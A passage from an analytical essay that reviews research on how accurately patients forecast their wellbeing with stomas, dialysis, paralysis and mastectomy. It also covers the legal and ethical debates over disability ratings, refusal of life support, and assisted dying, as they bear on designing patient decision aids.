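Disabled people also disagree with one another. Barnes quotes the disability-rights lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, who denied that disabled people were worse off and wrote of the pleasure of zooming through muggy streets in her power chair. Marsh contrasts Johnson with Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes bones break easily and who wrote that no amount of wisdom or compassion gained from it made the disorder itself good. Marsh thinks some activists are too quick to speak for disabled people in general. So letting a patients' group choose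 the testimony would not guarantee balance, because the group could leave out its own dissenters, just as a hospital could.

Critics have another reason to object when professionals attribute disabled people's contentment to psychology. As the Encyclopedia points out, much of what disabled people report isn't about feelings. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only pureed food, described running a therapy practice, owning her home, travelling, and taking her blender out to dinner with friends. A sceptic could suspect her of choosing the best details, but couldn't plausibly claim that she imagined the therapy practice. An aid could similarly have people with stomas describe an ordinary working day or a weekend away, as well as how satisfied they are.

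### Marking down the ratings of contented patients

The bioethicist Nir Eyal wants to keep patients' ratings but adjust them. His *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020) starts from the pattern in the colostomy surveys, where people who have recovered from a condition rate it lower than those who still have it. He asks why people who have come off dialysis rate it so badly if life on it is as good as current patients report.

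Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, explains the proposal and objects to it. Eyal would divide current patients' ratings of a condition by former patients' ratings to estimate the "bias of adapted patients", then use that ratio to correct current ratings. Suppose people with colostomies rate their lives at 0.85 and former patients rate the same state at 0.65, in line with the earlier figures. The ratio is:

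0.85 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.31

Eyal would extend such ratios to similar conditions that have no cure. If people with permanent stomas rated their lives at 0.92, the corrected figure would be:

0.92 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 0.70

In the earlier calculation, where life on drugs scored 0.85, this correction alone would turn a case for surgery into a case against it.

Menzel doubts that former patients are the better judges. Someone enjoying their recovery may forget how well they had adapted, and someone who chose a treatment has a motive to believe it made a big difference. He objects more seriously to correcting the ratings of incurable conditions. A rating is supposed to reflect what a condition is worth to the people who live with it. People with a permanent condition will probably never become former patients, so the correction adjusts their ratings to match those of people who don't exist. The colitis patient would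 be in this position, because surgeons can't restore a colon after removing it.

Whether such a discount is also disrespectful depends partly on its grounds. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a hearer give someone's word too little credit. Eyal's discount needn't involve prejudice, because it comes from comparing people who have all had the same condition. But it would be hard to defend if analysts applied it only to illness and disability. For example, divorced people presumably rate their former marriages lower than married people rate their current ones, yet nobody proposes discounting what happily married people say about their marriages.

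Disabled people have another reason to care how others use their ratings of their lives. Health economists multiply years of life by such ratings to compare treatments. If people with paraplegia rate their lives at 0.9, giving one of them ten more years counts as nine healthy years, while giving ten more years to someone in full health counts as ten. Menzel points out that a woman who would exchange ten years with paraplegia for nine without it has said how much she would like to walk, not that her life is worth less to her than other people's lives are to them. An aid that showed patients a "value of life with a stoma" of 0.85 would invite the same confusion. It would be better to show how many months of life people would have given up to live without one.

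### Adaptation as evidence in court

Evidence that disabled people live well can also be used to deny them money. Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger, American law professors sympathetic to the disability-rights movement, recommend this use in one kind of lawsuit.

American courts can award an injured person "hedonic damages" for lost enjoyment of life. To win them, lawyers present their clients as broken people, and judges have described disabled plaintiffs as no longer whole. Bagenstos and Schlanger argue that these awards rely on a forecasting error by jurors, most of whom have never been disabled. A trial makes the error worse by focusing jurors on the injury for days. In one case, the jury and the courts disregarded extensive evidence that a six-year-old who had lost three toes had adapted well.

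Bagenstos and Schlanger would abolish hedonic damages for disability because they think the awards spread the idea that disability is a tragedy and encourage injured people to see their own lives that way. They do not want injured people to receive less overall. They would still have courts award damages for pain, medical care, assistive technology, personal assistance and the cost of taking part in community life, which they think may come to more than plaintiffs usually get now.

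The critics' case for spending the money this way rests on what seems to make disabled people unhappy. They cite an analysis of 29 studies of people with spinal cord injuries, who reported a lower quality of life than people without disabilities. Their quality of life had very little to do with the severity of the injury and much more to do with family involvement, work, mobility and social integration. These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, since a contented person may find it easier to keep a job. But they suggest that a forecast of life with a disability depends partly on the services the person will have. A colitis patient with a good stoma nurse and an understanding employer has different prospects from one with neither, and an aid should include questions about such support before it gives an average.

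Bagenstos and Schlanger recognise that some people lose much of their enjoyment of life after an injury, yet they would deny everyone hedonic damages. Under their proposal, a plaintiff who sincerely testifies to such a loss would get nothing for it, partly because other people adapt. This resembles an aid telling a frightened patient that their fear is a known bias, but the plaintiff has a better claim to be right because they are describing how they feel now.

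An insurer could read that people with stomas are content and conclude that they don't need better bags. The economist Amartya Sen warned against this reasoning, arguing that disabled people shouldn't lose help they could otherwise claim just because they have a cheerful temperament. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, offers a way to agree with Sen without calling cheerful people irrational. She distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to someone's own interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy. A man who has stopped wanting to use the bus because it has no ramp may be living sensibly within his limits, but his contentment is not a reason to leave the bus without one.

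### Refusing life support after a spinal injury

Critics worry most about mistaken forecasts when the alternative to disability is death, because a patient who dies can never find out that the forecast was wrong. A person who wakes up paralysed and on a ventilator may within weeks ask doctors to switch it off, before they have left hospital or met anyone who lives well with a similar injury.

Larry McAfee, an engineer from Georgia, was paralysed from the neck down in a motorcycle accident in 1985. He spent years in hospitals and nursing homes, and in 1989 the courts allowed him to turn off his ventilator, but he didn't. Disability activists who had followed the case helped him move out of institutional care, and he lived until 1995. Critics often cite McAfee as proof that such requests are premature, but he had been paralysed for four years when he went to court and knew very well what his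 life was like. He hadn't foreseen that he could live outside an institution. Telling him that most people adapt would have been little use without the new home.

The English High Court considered the opposing concern in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B, a woman in her forties, was paralysed from the neck down by a bleed in her spinal cord. She repeatedly asked doctors to switch off her ventilator, but they wanted her to try rehabilitation first. One argument against her was that she couldn't make an informed refusal without having experienced rehabilitation. The judge rejected this because patients often have to choose a treatment before they can experience it, and requiring experience would take away the choice. The judge also found that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. Ms B died the following month, after another hospital agreed to withdraw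 the ventilator.

The judgment establishes that a competent adult may refuse treatment even if their forecast is wrong. It doesn't show that Ms B's forecast was accurate, and nobody can now test it. Waiting also meant that she spent about a year on a machine she didn't want. Many disability activists share the concern behind the ruling. Bagenstos and Schlanger describe most of them as opposed to paternalism, which is unsurprising because the movement began partly as a protest against professionals who made decisions for disabled people.

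A refusal doesn't necessarily depend on a gloomy forecast either. Shepherd reports a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, which leaves them conscious but almost completely paralysed, often able to move only their eyes. Of 168 people invited, 91 responded, and 65 gave usable answers about their quality of life. The researchers classed 47 as happy because they placed themselves at or above the midpoint of a scale from the worst period of their lives to the best period before the syndrome. People who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be classed as happy. But by Shepherd's count, about 16 of the 47 were at the midpoint or one step above it, and those who didn't reply may have been doing worse.

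Yet 58% of the participants did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, including 49% of those classed as happy. In another survey of 67 people with the syndrome, 67% did want resuscitation, so the proportion who would refuse it is not settled. But a person can evidently find their life tolerable, or even good, and still not want doctors to prolong it at any cost. An aid for such decisions should report what people with the condition chose as well as how they felt, because patients told only that most were happy might assume that nearly all of them wanted to be kept alive.

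The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Someone who defends Ms B's right to refuse treatment can also insist that she first have the chance to talk to people living at home on ventilators and hear what support she could get. Critics who fear for the newly injured can press hospitals to offer both early. The two sides disagree when a patient has heard all this, or doesn't want to hear it, and still asks to stop treatment.

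### Requests for an assisted death

A clinician assessing a request for assisted dying has to judge whether the request makes sense as well as whether the patient is allowed to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes how assumptions about disability can affect that judgement. The worse people think a condition is, the less likely they are to see a request to die as a sign that the patient's thinking has gone wrong. A doctor would look for depression if a healthy young man asked to die, but may find the same request reasonable from a newly paralysed man if the doctor shares his forecast of life with paralysis.

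The commentary *Disability, vulnerability and assisted death* reports that equating disability with suffering is a central concern for disabled people. It quotes researchers who found it deeply worrying that a disability itself, rather than an acquired medical condition, could justify euthanasia.

Canada is now the main example in this debate. Since 2021, its law has allowed assisted death for people who are not close to death if they have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, are in an advanced state of decline, and suffer intolerably. The assessment must normally take at least 90 days. Clinicians must tell the person about ways to relieve the suffering, including disability support, and agree that the person has seriously considered them. The law therefore requires something like a corrected forecast. But 90 days may be too short for someone newly disabled. People with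 permanent stomas were still reporting better lives six months after leaving hospital, and paralysis changes far more than a stoma does. Hearing about home care also does little for a person who can't get any. In 2025 the United Nations committee on disability rights urged Canada to repeal the part of the law that covers people who are not close to death.

Supporters of the law reply that the critics are paternalistic. They see no reason why disabled people should need protection from judging their own suffering unbearable when dying people may make the same judgement. Some disabled people have gone to court to win that right, and an aid that treated every such request as a forecasting error would be unjust to them. Evidence about adaptation is mostly irrelevant to someone who has lived with a condition for twenty years, because they already know how far they have adapted.

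### What American hospitals may tell patients

In the United States, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule detailing how the law applies to medical treatment. Under the rule, a hospital may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a patient's disability, or because staff believe that life with a disability is not worth living.

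The rule leaves patients free to refuse treatment, but forbids hospitals to discriminate in how they seek consent to give, withhold or withdraw it. A doctor who pressed only disabled patients to forgo resuscitation could break the rule even if they all agreed. It also allows providers to inform patients about the implications of different treatments, based on "current medical knowledge or the best available objective evidence". This permits a hospital's aid to present research on adaptation but doesn't require it, so a hospital doesn't break the rule merely by saying nothing about life with a stoma.

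The rule took effect in July 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued that September to overturn it, objecting mainly to its statements on gender dysphoria and on services outside institutions. Even in full force, the rule binds only recipients of federal funds, so it would cover a chatbot that a hospital offers its patients but not necessarily one that a patient uses at home.

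## How accurate patients' forecasts are

An ideal study of patients' forecasts would ask patients before an operation how they expected to feel one year after it, then ask the same patients a year later how they felt. Few studies do this. Many instead compare healthy people's guesses about an illness with reports from people who have had it for years. These comparisons can show that healthy people misjudge the illness, but the patients who would use an AI decision aid face a real choice and may make a different mistake or none.

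### A week of dialysis patients' moods

The study that Desmond and colleagues cite found that people on dialysis rate their quality of life higher than healthy people guess. Either healthy people are wrong about dialysis, or patients make their lives sound better than they are. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to find out which by measuring moods as they happened, in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*.

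The study included 49 patients who needed a machine to filter their blood three times a week, and 49 healthy people matched to them by age, sex, race and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, for most of them about once every 90 minutes. At each beep, they rated their mood just before it, from -2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients answered 39 times on average. Afterwards, participants estimated how the week had gone and what their moods would be in other circumstances.

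| Average mood, from -2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | -0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The healthy people imagined that they had been on dialysis for at least a year and expected their average mood to be unpleasant. The patients' average mood was pleasant. The healthy people's forecast implied a drop of 1.21 points from their own measured mood, but the two groups' measured moods differed by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. With so few participants, the true difference might be as large as 0.3 points, still only about a quarter of the drop the healthy people expected.

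Patients also remembered their week accurately, so there was little sign that they exaggerated. But they made a forecasting error too. They thought that without kidney disease their mood would have averaged 1.16, well above what the healthy people reported. If people with colostomies similarly overestimate how happy they would be with normal bowels, that could explain part of the 18 months of life they would give up to have them.

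Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and unhappy patients may have been more likely to refuse. Riis and colleagues gave a short questionnaire to most of those who declined, and the 79% who answered rated their typical mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants. This is reassuring, but a single summary answer is weaker evidence than a week of readings, and many patients said they were too tired to fill in the questionnaire. All the participants had been on dialysis for at least three months, and for 3.3 years on average, so the study missed the first weeks of treatment and anyone who had died or stopped dialysis.

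The larger problem for a decision aid is that the forecasts came from healthy people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. A patient with failing kidneys may have spent years with symptoms, talked to doctors about dialysis and met people who were on it. The study is strong evidence that healthy people misjudge life on dialysis, but no one in it was deciding whether to start.

### What a seven means to someone who is ill

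Patients and healthy people may also mean different things by the same answer. Someone who has spent years on dialysis might call an afternoon "very pleasant" that a healthy person would call "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule out this effect, called scale recalibration.

Peter Ubel, a physician who worked on the dialysis study, and his colleagues asked older Americans to rate their health from 0 to 100. They told some people that 100 meant "perfect health", others that it meant perfect health for someone their age, and others that it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. Ratings depended on the wording, which suggests that an 85-year-old who rates her health at 80 may be making allowances for her age. People with stomas might make similar allowances for their condition.

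Other tests suggest that recalibration can't explain the whole gap between patients and outsiders. If the gap arose because people interpret vague labels differently, defining each point on the scale should shrink it, but in a web survey by Jonathan Baron and others, doing so made the gap grow. Riis and colleagues report that when Heather Lacey and others studied people with emphysema, a lung disease that makes breathing difficult, the gap persisted on scales that recalibration cannot affect. Ranking, for example, can avoid this problem because a person who ranks life with emphysema above life with some other illness compares the two directly and doesn't have to decide what an 80 means.

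How a researcher introduces a survey can also affect the answers. In a telephone study of people with Parkinson's disease, callers told some patients that the survey was about Parkinson's and others that it was about the general population. Patients' satisfaction with their lives was more closely correlated with their satisfaction with their health when the caller had mentioned Parkinson's, probably because the introduction led them to think about their illness when judging their lives. People with stomas might similarly describe their lives differently to a stoma clinic than to a national survey, though this effect is distinct from recalibration.

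Patients' ratings are not perfectly comparable with healthy people's, but the gap between what outsiders expect and what patients report is too large and persistent to be only a matter of language. The scale is not precise enough for an aid to report small differences, such as a score of 7.1 for people with stomas and 7.3 for other people.

### Before and after becoming disabled

Comparing patients with other people leaves out what the patients were like before they became ill. Long-running household surveys fill this gap by interviewing the same people every year, some of whom become disabled. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas used two such surveys, one German and one British. Hiller (2023) describes the German results in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*. People with mild disabilities became only slightly less satisfied with their lives, but those with moderate or severe disabilities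 became much less satisfied, and their satisfaction did not recover over five years. After Lucas allowed for lost work and income, disabled participants' satisfaction was still half a standard deviation below its starting level.

Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used the same two surveys and found a partial recovery. Their main analysis covers British people who said they were too sick or disabled to work. They called people "moderately disabled" if they could do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes, and "severely disabled" if they couldn't do one or more of these. Among the 61 people who had answered for at least five consecutive years around the time they became disabled, life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from about 4.8 to 3.7 in the first year of disability and had risen to 4.1 two years later.

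To separate the effect of disability from other changes, the two economists estimated how much it lowers satisfaction at first and how much of that loss remains after three years. For moderate disability, the initial effect was -0.407 points. Having been disabled for the previous three years changed this by -0.055 and +0.266:

-0.407 - 0.055 + 0.266 = -0.196

About half of the loss had therefore gone. For severe disability, the equivalent sum is:

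-0.600 - 0.055 + 0.249 = -0.406

Here about a third had gone.

These figures come from a fixed-effects analysis, which compares each person with themselves in other years. When Oswald and Powdthavee used a random-effects analysis, which also draws on differences between people, the recovery disappeared. They think Lucas may have found no recovery because his method was closer to random effects, but they could not fully explain the disagreement. There is some reason to prefer the fixed-effects result, because people who became disabled had been less satisfied than average beforehand, and comparing them with everybody else can make that existing difference look like lasting damage. However, the size of the recovery is uncertain even with fixed effects. People who stayed in the survey throughout recovered more than 60% of the loss from severe disability.

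Given these results, no one can promise the colitis patient that they will be back to normal within a year or two. But the results don't show that gloomy forecasts are accurate, because neither study collected forecasts. Someone might expect to lose three points out of seven, but lose only one and then regain a third of it. Their forecast would be far too gloomy even though their loss was lasting.

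The surveys also measured life satisfaction, whereas the dialysis study mainly measured mood from moment to moment, and a person can often be in a good mood and still be less satisfied with their life. Riis and colleagues asked about satisfaction in a tenth of their prompts and found no significant difference, but a sample of 49 pairs of patients and healthy people could miss a modest one. The British survey counted people as disabled only if they couldn't work, but many people with stomas do work.

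### Good lives on average, with exceptions

Hiller reviewed this literature because he thought other philosophers were relying on a poor summary of it. Bagenstos and Schlanger had written that people who acquire disabilities typically lose little or no enjoyment of life in the long run. Hiller checked the three works they cited for this claim. One was a polemic against assisted suicide, and another covered only spinal cord injury. The third, a large American survey from 1990, found that disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied with their lives, though over two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied.

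Hiller's own search found ten studies since 2000 that compared disabled people in general with non-disabled people. Nearly all found lower well-being among disabled people. The exceptions were two papers by one economist, who counted people as disabled if they reported poor health two years in a row, so some may have been ill and then recovered. In studies that gave absolute scores, disabled people's averages were usually on the satisfied side of the scale. Hiller concludes that disabled people typically live good lives, but limits this conclusion to wealthy countries. He wrote the review alone and used a narrative method, but he set his selection criteria in advance.

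Averages also hide large differences by severity. In the 1990 survey, 86% of people with slight disabilities were satisfied with their lives, compared with 49% of those with very severe ones. In some studies, adults born with spina bifida or cerebral palsy were about as satisfied as anyone else. But they never had to give up an earlier way of living, so they are a poor guide for someone about to get a stoma at 28. Hiller warns that the findings vary so much that anyone who wants to show that disability makes no difference can find a study to cite. A careless designer of a decision aid could also rely on such a study.

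The hopeful findings apply least well to chronic pain. Hiller reports that pain, and the sleep people lose to it, contribute considerably to lower well-being in many conditions. In rheumatoid arthritis, lower quality of life is associated with pain and lost physical function. Migraine severely lowers health-related quality of life, and chronic migraine lowers it more than occasional attacks do. Hiller has had chronic migraines for decades and writes that he finds it hard to see them as a mere difference. The dialysis patients reported scarcely more pain than healthy people (1.4 versus 1.1 on a scale from 0 to 6), so their good moods are weak evidence of how people fare when they hurt every day.

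This distinction may favour surgery for the colitis patient. Their disease already causes pain, broken sleep and unpredictable flares. A stoma can leak and make the skin sore, but one that works well need not cause constant pain. The patient might therefore get used to the stoma more easily than to another ten years of active colitis. No study in Hiller's review tested this, and he lists the difference between constant and intermittent conditions among those researchers have neglected.

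Depression needs to be considered separately because low mood is part of the condition. A patient can feel well while still having a stoma, but someone whose depression no longer affects their mood has largely recovered from it. It would therefore make no sense to tell depressed patients that people adapt to depression as they do to dialysis. Depression can also accompany a physical condition. Hiller cites high rates of it among people with multiple sclerosis, and higher levels among adults who injured their spinal cords when young than among other people. A patient who is depressed before an operation may make a gloomier forecast than they otherwise would, and showing them an average from other patients won't treat the depression.

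### Forecasts before breast surgery and kidney transplants

Some of the best evidence on patients who face a real choice comes from breast cancer. Many women can choose between removing the breast (mastectomy) and removing only the tumour, and those who have a mastectomy can choose whether to have the breast reconstructed. In *The choice for breast cancer surgery*, Waljee, Ubel and colleagues (2011) asked 59 women awaiting surgery to predict how they would rate quality of life after each option on a scale of 1 to 100. They compared these predictions with ratings from more than a thousand women who had already had one of the operations.

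| Operation | Predicted | Reported by other women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastectomy alone | 56.8 | 83.7 | 26.9 |
| Mastectomy with reconstruction | 73.4 | 83.9 | 10.5 |
| Removing only the tumour | 72.2 | 88.6 | 16.4 |

Women were too pessimistic about everything, especially mastectomy without reconstruction. They also expected more stigma than women reported after surgery. But the predictions and the results came from different women. A woman who dreads losing a breast lowers the average forecast for mastectomy, but she may then choose a different operation, so her experience is never included in the mastectomy results. The same could happen with stomas. If the patients who would cope worst are the ones who refuse a stoma, the gap between forecast and outcome would exaggerate the error.

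The surgeon Clara Lee and her colleagues at Ohio State University avoided this problem by following the same women from before their mastectomy until a year after it. The conference abstract *Do Patients Mis-Predict Future Well-Being in Decisions about Breast Reconstruction after Mastectomy?* reports that the women predicted their happiness, quality of life, body image, sexual attractiveness, physical sensations and pain at 12 months. The final sample included 54 women who did not have reconstruction and 42 who did, according to Medical Xpress' *Patients often mispredict well-being after mastectomy* (2018). Those without reconstruction had underestimated their future well-being on every measure, while those with it had overestimated theirs. In particular, the women who had reconstruction were less happy with their appearance than they had expected, according to Ohio State University's *many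 women who choose breast reconstruction are less satisfied than expected*.

In both studies, women expected life after mastectomy without reconstruction to be worse than patients reported, so the gap is unlikely to be just a result of comparing different women. The studies disagree about reconstruction. Waljee and Ubel's team asked every woman about it, including those who might never have considered it, whereas Lee asked women who had decided to have it and presumably thought it would help. In Lee's study, losing a breast and having one reconstructed both changed women's lives less than they had expected, as impact bias would predict if patients see mastectomy as a loss and reconstruction as a remedy.

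Women who forecast less accurately in Lee's study had more regret a year later, but they were no less satisfied with their decisions, according to CancerNetwork's *Patients Had Inaccurate Expectations of Well-Being After Mastectomy*. Better forecasts might have spared these women some regret, but an unexpected complication could also cause both a forecasting error and regret, and no decision aid could have prevented the complication.

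In more recent research, patients report after surgery whether it was better or worse than they had expected. In *Understanding Patient Decision-Making in Breast Cancer Surgery*, a survey published in 2025, 32% of women who had one breast removed found the pain worse than expected, compared with 58% of the 26 women who also had the healthy breast removed as a precaution. Bigger operations may more often turn out worse than patients expect, but 26 is a small group, and the women reported their expectations from memory.

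Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, found that patients' quality of life improved after a kidney transplant, but by less than the patients had predicted. In interviews published in 2025 as *Characterizing the Experiences and Educational Needs of Patients and Caregivers*, some patients and relatives said they had believed a new kidney would cure everything and were disappointed to learn that it was another form of treatment. How accurate a forecast looks probably also depends on when patients are asked about their life after the transplant. A man interviewed for a British study, *Changes in quality of life (QoL) and other patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)*, described a euphoria after his transplant that gradually faded into normality, so his forecast might have looked accurate at one month but too hopeful at twelve.

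Kidney patients can also be optimistic about one thing and pessimistic about another. In one American study covered by *Perceived Life Expectancy Among Dialysis Recipients*, 81% of people on dialysis thought they were certain to survive the next year. This is a belief about survival rather than a forecast of how they would feel, but it shows why an aid shouldn't assume that a patient who dreads a treatment is pessimistic in general.

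### The first months after an operation

Patients' expectations may change after an operation. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, surveyed people soon after an amputation, when they had some experience of their condition but were still recovering. The patients rated their well-being on a composite scale and predicted what it would be three months later. On average, they started at 56.2 and predicted 63.4, but their actual score three months later was 56.1. They had also expected their general health and physical functioning to improve, but neither improved significantly.

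A parallel study followed people with new stomas, about a third of whom had inflammatory bowel disease, which includes ulcerative colitis. Participants expected their well-being to rise by about ten points in the month after their first survey, but it rose by about four. Their physical functioning improved roughly as much as they had predicted.

At the end of that month, the same patients recalled an improvement of about nine points. They had apparently remembered the recovery they expected instead of the smaller one they had reported. Scale recalibration might explain some of the difference, because a patient who is doing better may also start to expect more. Either way, a patient whose testimonial says "I was miserable at first and now I'm fine" may be sincere and still overstate the improvement.

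These results don't fit easily with the idea that patients simply underestimate how well they will adapt. Before an operation, many people seem to expect too much lasting misery, but soon after it they seem to expect too much improvement. An aid that kept reassuring people after surgery could leave them wondering why they weren't better yet. However, the samples were small, with 32 amputees in the well-being comparison, and a few months is a short time to learn to live without a leg. The researchers also excluded four people who needed further amputations during the study, so the results for all the patients may have been worse.

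The colostomy study that found improvement among patients with permanent stomas, but not temporary ones, came from the same hospital. Both papers describe approaching 107 patients and excluding 11, so they appear to draw on largely the same people. Their findings are compatible, because patients can improve and still fall short of what they had hoped. Peeters and colleagues found no significant difference between the permanent and temporary groups in how well they predicted their progress.

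Of the 30 patients in the permanent group in that paper, 18 had cancer and eight had inflammatory bowel disease. Life after surgery may look good to someone with cancer simply because they are alive, but the colitis patient would compare it with life on another drug.

Smith and colleagues also found that leaks and other symptoms bothered both groups more as the months passed, even while the permanent group's satisfaction with life was rising. People may adapt to having a stoma without adapting to its daily annoyances. *Affective Forecasting*, the Happier Lives Institute's November 2025 overview, describes a similar effect that psychologists call the region-beta paradox, in which intense feelings can fade sooner than mild ones. One explanation is that people find ways to cope with a major shock but just put up with a small irritation.

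### Feelings about the bag and feelings about life

Whether a forecast counts as wrong also depends on what researchers later ask. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed recent studies of people outside medical care and found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts. They cite earlier work suggesting one reason for these mixed results. People predict fairly well how they will feel about an event when researchers later ask about that event, but they look much less accurate when researchers ask how they feel in general.

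A patient who says "I would hate having a bag" may be right, but would be wrong to conclude that they will therefore be unhappy most of the time. Surveys of mood or life satisfaction can provide evidence against that conclusion, but not against the statement about the bag. Some people with colostomies report good lives and would still give up months of life to be rid of the stoma, so they seem to hate it without being unhappy overall. Software that reads a patient's typed comments could easily confuse the two predictions and tell the patient they were mistaken about something they had predicted correctly.

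Patel and Urry also distinguish between getting the level right and getting the order right. Suppose three patients predict that they will rate life with a stoma 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a year later they rate it 6, 8 and 10. Each forecast was three points too low, but together the forecasts ranked the patients correctly. People's forecasts tend to be more accurate about order than about level. If that holds for surgery, a patient who is unusually afraid of a stoma may know something about themselves that an aid would discard by replacing their forecast with the group average.

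Age may also affect the direction of the error. In *Divergent directions of bias*, 34 students overestimated how pleasant they would find a set of images a week later, while 34 people over 65 underestimated it. All the participants were healthy, and looking at pictures is very different from having an operation. Still, the result makes it less likely that a single adjustment would suit patients of every age.

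### Which way the colitis patient might err

The studies differ in who made the forecast and whose experience the researchers compared it with.

| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Compared with | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Mood on dialysis | Dialysis patients | Much too gloomy |
| Women awaiting breast surgery | Life after mastectomy alone | Other women | Much too gloomy |
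| Women having mastectomy alone | Their own well-being a year later | Themselves | Too gloomy |
| Women having reconstruction | Their own well-being a year later | Themselves | Too hopeful |
| Kidney transplant patients | Their own improvement | Themselves | Too hopeful |
| People with new amputations or stomas | Their own improvement within months | Themselves | Too hopeful |

The evidence of forecasting errors is strongest for healthy people imagining a stable, long-term condition that isn't very painful. Among patients facing a real decision, the direction of the error seems to depend on whether they see the treatment as a loss or a remedy, although this pattern comes from only a handful of studies.

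For the colitis patient, surgery is both a loss and a remedy. They would lose their colon and gain a bag, but they would probably be rid of the urgency and the nights in the bathroom. They may expect too much misery from the bag and too much happiness from the relief. If the two errors are about the same size, their overall forecast could be nearly right. This might be why the survey of colitis patients found almost no difference between those who had had the operation and those who had not, although it had no separate questions about the bag and the relief. The third drug is also a remedy, and the transplant results suggest that the patient could expect too much from it too.

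Boyd's colostomy ratings are consistent with a gloomier bias, but they came from people with a different disease who weren't choosing between these treatments. Peter Ubel co-authored five of the other studies (those on dialysis, amputation, colostomy and transplant, and one of the two on breast surgery), and several of these recruited patients in or around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The findings may still be right, and Clara Lee's team independently reached a similar conclusion about mastectomy, but five papers from overlapping teams give less assurance than five from unconnected teams would.

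None of these studies asked people with severe colitis to forecast life with a permanent stoma and then checked their forecasts against what happened. A study like the Swedish one could do this inexpensively by adding a few questions before treatment. Patients could predict how they would feel about the stoma bag, their health and their lives as a whole, both with the treatment they were about to have and with the one they had declined. Only the predictions about the chosen treatment could be checked against what the same person later experienced, but those about the declined treatment would show whether patients tend to choose surgery because they are hopeful about it or because they have lost hope in the drugs.

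## Whether correction improves predictions and decisions

Psychologists have tried to improve people's forecasts with thinking exercises, videos and reports from people who have already been through the event. A correction might change a patient's forecast, make it more accurate, change their choice of treatment, or lead to a life they later judge to be better. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others, and most experiments on illness have measured only whether forecasts changed.

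Suppose the colitis patient predicts that they would rate life with a stoma at 3 out of 10, then raises the prediction to 6 after using an aid. If they have the operation and rate their life at 5 a year later, the aid made the forecast more accurate, but if they rate it at 3, the aid made the forecast less accurate. They may believe the new forecast and still choose the third drug because they care about keeping their body intact. And if they choose surgery and do well, they might have done just as well on the drug.

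An aid can also improve a group's average forecast without making any patient's forecast more accurate. Imagine two patients who predict ratings of 3 and 7 and later report 5 and 9, so each forecast was two points too low. An aid that persuaded both patients to predict 7, the average of the later ratings, would bring the average error to zero, but each forecast would still be off by two points, one too high and the other too low.

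### Exercises about the rest of life and about recovery

If patients forecast badly because they think only about the stoma bag, asking them to describe an ordinary Tuesday with a stoma should help. A surgeon following Halpern and Arnold's advice might do this. Peter Ubel and his collaborators tested exercises that widened attention in this way. Walsh and Ayton (2009) report in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* that the exercises had only a limited effect on people's forecasts, and they cite three other papers with similar results.

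The exercises may have been too weak. *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, a paper on why people mispredict their feelings, describes an experiment by Ayton, Pott and Elwakili in which filling in a diary of future activities improved forecasts more than thinking about how other people would react. Psychologists disagree about why the diary helped. Widening attention may also be counterproductive when the subject is illness. A patient who imagines a whole Tuesday will remember that they could still play football, but may also think of the long commute and the shared office toilet.

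*Disability and Sunshine* (Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein, 2005) reports more success with exercises about adaptation. People who recalled how their emotions had faded after past events then predicted a modestly better quality of life with paraplegia. The exercise moved healthy people's forecasts towards what people with paraplegia report, but none of the participants became paralysed, so the experiment can't show that anyone predicted their own future more accurately.

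Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tried an adaptation exercise online with 359 people. They used the person trade-off, a method in which people compare programmes that save different groups of patients. Someone who thinks that saving 125 people with paraplegia is as good as saving 100 healthy people gives life with paraplegia a value of 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. Some participants considered patients who already had paraplegia, and others considered patients who would survive but become paralysed. Half of each group first thought about their own ability to adapt to bad events in general and to paraplegia.

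The exercise raised the value people placed on saving patients in both situations (p = 0.03 for existing paraplegia and p = 0.05 for new paraplegia) and brought the two values to within 2% of each other. Damschroder and her co-authors suggest that people who haven't done the exercise dwell on the difficult early months and forget that patients adapt.

This evidence supports correcting patients less strongly than it appears to. The person trade-off measures whose lives people would save, so people might change their answers because they came to think the comparison was unfair to disabled people. The exercise also contained hints about the answer the researchers expected. And it is not obvious that the two values should be almost equal, because a newly paralysed person still has to get through the early months, as the colitis patient would.

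A larger experiment by the same team found no effect. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2008) asked 1,117 people from a demographically balanced American internet panel to value four conditions. These were paraplegia, below-the-knee amputation, colostomy and severe pain, according to an earlier conference abstract of the same title (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005). Some participants did the adaptation exercise and others didn't, and within each group some used the time trade-off and others the standard gamble.

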